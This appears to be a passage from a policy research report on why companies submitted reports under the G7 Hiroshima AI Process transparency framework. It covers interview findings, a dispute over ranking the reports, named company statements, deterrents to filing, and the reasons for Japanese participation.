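The sample is narrower than "11 of the first 19" suggests. All 11 companies had pledged in February 2025 to submit a report, so the interviews left out every organisation that had reported without a pledge. Seven of the companies were Japanese and four were American (Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI and Google). It is unclear whether Anthropic was interviewed later. *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) thanks the company for cooperating in the interviews, but *広島AIプロセス(HAIP)報告枠組みとは？* (Ema, 2025), published ten days later, lists only the original 11.

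The main finding was that companies wrote for different readers, and that their motives depended on whom they had in mind:

| Intended readers | Examples | What companies wanted |
|---|---|---|
| International bodies | The OECD and G7 partners | Visibility, and a way to show they follow international norms |
| Policymakers | Ministries, regulators, legislators | Trust, and influence on regulation |
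| Business partners | Corporate customers, outside developers | Clear contracts and clear responsibility for risks |
| The public | Consumers, shareholders, students looking for jobs | Trust and a stronger brand |
| The company's own staff | Employees in different departments | A shared understanding of AI governance |

Some companies openly hoped to influence the rules that would later apply to them. Some also hoped that national laws would become compatible enough with the framework to reduce duplicate reporting. Companies that sell to other businesses wanted a document that customers could use when choosing a supplier. Many interviewees valued preparing the report because it made departments compare what they were doing.

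For some companies, that work mostly meant rearranging information they had already published, while others had to collect new data. Several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to the departments involved, and the work fell around the end of Japan's financial year in March. Interviewees also said few people inside or outside their companies understood why the framework mattered. One thought recognition from shareholders and institutional investors could become a strong incentive, which implies that it was not yet one in spring 2025.

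### The dispute over ranking

Most of the interviewees met again at the University of Tokyo on 3 June 2025, with academics and officials from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Cabinet Office. The meeting's rules barred anyone from attributing remarks to a speaker. When the researchers presented criteria for evaluating the reports and a sample ranking, some participants objected strongly.

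The researchers did not name the objectors or say how their companies had scored. In their July slides, Ema and colleagues wrote that many companies opposed any ranking that ignored differences between business models. The objection is reasonable, because a company that gives its test results to customers under contract could score badly for public disclosure even if its tests are thorough. The researchers also warned that companies might write their reports to raise their scores and become less open about problems. They based this warning on Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it.

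However, a ranking would also expose companies with weak practices. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies may resist closer comparison for this reason. Because the record is anonymous, it is impossible to tell how much of the opposition came from principle and how much from self-interest.

Ema and colleagues largely accepted the objections. They recommended treating a report as "credit for transparency efforts" and leaving external audits to other schemes. They still wanted someone to verify the accuracy of reports, and in their July slides they gave government agencies and courts the job of stopping deceptive practices. *Future Developments of HAIP*, a summary of a July 2025 event by Japan's AI Safety Institute, also lists avoiding rankings among the framework's key challenges.

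Without comparison, though, a company gains little from a better report. Bogen and colleagues point out that outsiders struggle to see which companies have stronger practices, so companies that want to improve their reputation have less reason to take part. Companies may therefore want credit for being more open than their competitors while opposing the comparisons that would show it.

### Statements by named companies

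Salesforce has given the fullest public explanation, in two articles on the OECD's AI website. In *Building a responsible AI future* (2025), its head of global public policy, Aliki Foinikopoulou, wrote that business customers require trust and responsibility when they adopt AI. In *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026), a colleague wrote that Salesforce's multinational customers have to prepare separate compliance documents for each jurisdiction, even when the AI agent and its safeguards are the same. The colleague argued that a common framework could let one set of commitments count in San Francisco, Tokyo and Brussels.

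This is mostly a hope for now, as the article names no regulator that accepts a Hiroshima report in place of its own paperwork. Salesforce also welcomes comparison more warmly than the objectors in Tokyo did, and expects public reports to start a "race to the top".

Most of the other named statements come from two Japanese sources. *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), a guide for future participants, includes signed case studies from six companies. *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (University of Tokyo, 2025) describes an event on 27 November 2025 at which eight companies spoke for about a minute each.

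**Customers and investors.** Preferred Networks, which develops language models, wrote in the handbook that its report helped it earn clients' trust and gave its business teams clear material to show them. NTT's Muneki Nemoto made the most specific claim of a commercial benefit, saying at the event that the company had received more requests for advice from global companies and more inquiries from institutional investors. But he gave no figures and linked the increase to NTT's presentations at events, so the report itself may have contributed little.

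**Influence on rules.** NEC's Miho Naganuma said the company joined because it expected the framework to match future Japanese policy and wanted industry to have a say while officials were still designing it. As a global company, NEC also wanted rules and terms that work across borders. Microsoft wrote that it aimed to advance international norms and show what transparency can look like in practice. Preferred Networks wanted smaller developers to have a voice alongside large corporations.

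These reasons match the wider business lobby's position. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), published the day before the first target date, called the framework a "promising potential tool" for coherent global governance. The group favoured compatible rules across countries and stressed that companies share information at their own discretion.

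Some companies said that taking part helped them manage AI internally. Rakuten said the exercise gave separate parts of the company a common picture of its AI work, and it found that it could adapt many existing IT controls. Microsoft Japan also mentioned a better shared understanding among staff. ABEJA's Naohiro Furukawa, who had handled AI governance there alone since joining in 2020, said that difficult questions revealed aspects he had overlooked. SoftBank said that taking part improved its ethics training and its rules for using generative AI.

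KDDI also valued the chance to review its progress, but its method shows that a report may require little new information. Its coordinator, Koichi Takagi, replaced "your organization" in the questions with KDDI's name and used generative AI tools such as ChatGPT to draft answers from public sources. Staff then checked the drafts and consulted other departments. At Fujitsu, which relied more on people, one employee gathered material from research, ethics, quality and security teams and from overseas offices, and reconciled their different priorities.

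Furukawa said that an invitation from Ema was a key trigger for ABEJA's participation. This is more believable than a general statement about responsible AI because it does nothing to improve the company's image. The same is true of NEC's interest in future policy.

Short promotional quotations are much weaker evidence, because they are closer to slogans than to accounts of a decision. The University of Tokyo's *Practical AI Governance from the Hiroshima AI Process* (2025), a flyer for the handbook, has one line each from Microsoft, KDDI, NTT, SoftBank and Preferred Networks. The wording differs in the Japanese version, the University of Tokyo's *実践的AIガバナンス 広島AIプロセスから学ぶ*. The English line describes SoftBank as "aiming to advance" the ethical use of AI, but the Japanese line describes it as already embedding ethical use within the company and increasing trust.

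Neither the handbook nor the event account contains a statement from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon or OpenText. OpenAI and Google gave anonymous interviews, and a Google representative spoke at the July event, but Japan AISI's summary does not include the remarks. As a result, none of the reasons attributed to named companies come from the three clear frontier developers on the register.

A company's public enthusiasm has also been a poor predictor of whether it reports again promptly. SoftBank, Preferred Networks and ABEJA all described benefits in 2025 but have not reported again.

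### What discourages companies

Bogen and colleagues looked beyond the companies that had reported, collecting 110 responses to an online survey and also interviewing developers, deployers, civil society representatives and people who had helped design the framework. They found respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the sample does not represent the AI industry. Researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. About half of all respondents knew of the framework but not in detail.

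Bogen and colleagues describe incentives similar to those from Tokyo. A company can use the questionnaire to clarify responsibilities, find gaps and bring existing policies together. It may also gain public trust, attract staff or influence future governance. They add that if nobody can tell how companies apply the practices they describe, companies and outside observers may come to see the reports as one more compliance task or public relations exercise.

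The main deterrents also appeared in the Tokyo interviews, even though those covered only companies that had filed:

| Deterrent | Bogen and colleagues | Ema and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Small firms may lack the people and policy knowledge | Japanese companies struggled to coordinate departments |
| Unclear questions | Deciding what to include takes time | Many interviewees did not know what some questions meant or how much detail to give |
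| Doubts about relevance | Some specialised firms thought the framework was for foundation model developers | Companies that both build and use AI did not know which role to answer for |
| Little visible reward | Outsiders struggle to see which companies have better practices | Few people knew about the framework |

The companies in the last column reported despite some of the same obstacles, so these obstacles alone do not explain why one company files a report and another does not. Large companies can handle them more easily, so the obstacles better explain why small firms are absent than why large ones are.

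Doubts about relevance probably affect deployers most. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not know how the developer trained or tested it. Bogen and colleagues found that some deployers did not think the framework applied to them, while others did not realise that the reports could help them choose suppliers. The OECD addressed several of these complaints in version 2.0, but shortening the form does not reward companies for reporting. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers could consider good reports when they award contracts or funding.

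According to their published questionnaire, Bogen and colleagues did not directly ask people from organisations that had not filed for their own organisation's reasons, such as objections from its lawyers or a belief that filing had no benefit. They asked which sections "may be difficult for organizations to complete or disincentivize organizations from submitting". This question focused on problems with the form, and respondents could answer it with guesses about other organisations. Bogen and colleagues also give no counts for the deterrents, so readers cannot rank them by importance.

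### Why so many Japanese companies reported

Nine of the 2025 reports came from Japan, more than from any other country. The usual explanations are that the framework originated in Japan, that the government encouraged participation, and that the framework fits Japan's new AI law. All three are plausible, but the evidence for them differs.

**Japanese origin.** NEC mentioned the strong involvement of Japanese officials when explaining why it expected the framework to match future policy. Nemoto said the process had raised Japan's international presence and that NTT had joined the discussions as part of that momentum. Both companies had also advised on the questions, so they were connected to the work early. This is direct evidence for NEC and NTT, but it does not show that the other seven joined for the same reason.

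Although the process began in Japan, companies had to write their reports in English. Yoichi Iida, an adviser at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications who has led much of Japan's work on the process, said at the November event that this placed a considerable burden on Japanese companies.

**Government outreach.** *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (Teramura and Iida, 2025) lists all seven Japanese companies from the first round as members of the Partners' Community, which promotes the framework. But all seven had pledged to submit reports before the community began, so membership cannot explain their decision. Earlier contact with officials might explain it, but none of the seven publicly named a request from the ministry as its reason.

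The evidence of outreach is better for later participants, though the outreach appears to have come from a researcher rather than the ministry. ABEJA joined in November 2025 after Ema invited it. Outreach since then has had modest results in Japan, where only two new organisations reported in 2026 despite the handbooks from the university and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. France's ten newcomers suggest that a government hosting the G7 can attract companies, but hosting is not enough by itself, since Italy also hosted and has no reports.

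**The AI law.** The timing rules out the simplest version of this explanation:

- **4 February 2025:** a government study group published its interim report on AI regulation.
- **7 February:** the seven Japanese companies pledged to report.
- **28 February:** the Cabinet approved the bill and sent it to parliament.
- **11 to 23 April:** the seven companies filed.
- **28 May:** parliament passed the bill.
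- **4 June:** the government promulgated the law.

No law was in force when the earlier companies reported, but they could have anticipated one. NEC said it expected the framework to match future policy, and officials later confirmed at the July event that they planned to align guidelines under the law with the Hiroshima principles. The law was fully in force by the time Hitachi and ABEJA reported in November, though ABEJA did not cite it as a reason.

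Promotional material overstates the legal connection. The University of Tokyo's notice for a July 2025 webinar, *What is the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Reporting Framework?* (2025), describes the law as one that "explicitly aligns with HAIP". Under the outline of Article 13 that Ema quotes, the state is to prepare guidelines in line with the purpose of international norms, but the outline does not name the Hiroshima process. The law has no penalties, and Ema said at the November event that filing a report does not by itself amount to compliance. Filing can help a company prepare for what the guidelines may contain.

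The motive with the clearest support is therefore expected fit with future policy, but that support comes from one company. Ema and colleagues did not interview any Japanese companies that had stayed out of the framework, so they had no comparison group to show how the participants differed.

### How far to trust the explanations

Nearly all the evidence comes from companies that volunteered to take part and explained their decision afterwards. At the November event, the moderator asked NEC, SoftBank and ABEJA why they had joined, but asked NTT, Rakuten and Microsoft Japan what benefits they had seen. A benefit that a company noticed after joining may not have been a reason for its decision. Companies that gained little also had less reason to speak at an event about the value of reporting.

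The people who questioned the companies wanted the framework to succeed. Ema, who advises Japan's AI Safety Institute, invited a company to join and, with Kudo and Jitsuzumi, proposed a publicity campaign and an annual summit in Hiroshima. Iida opened the June meeting, so companies discussed the framework in front of one of its main promoters. The ministry and companies that had filed supported the handbook, and staff from all nine Japanese companies gave feedback on it. Its list of benefits includes the claim, made without data, that transparency directly influences investment decisions.

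Bogen and colleagues were more distant from the process but had ties to the industry. They disclose that Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and that one author, Joshua Meltzer, had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time of publication. These ties do not invalidate the findings, which include plain criticism of the reports, but researchers with no stake in persuading companies to file still need to interview those that declined.
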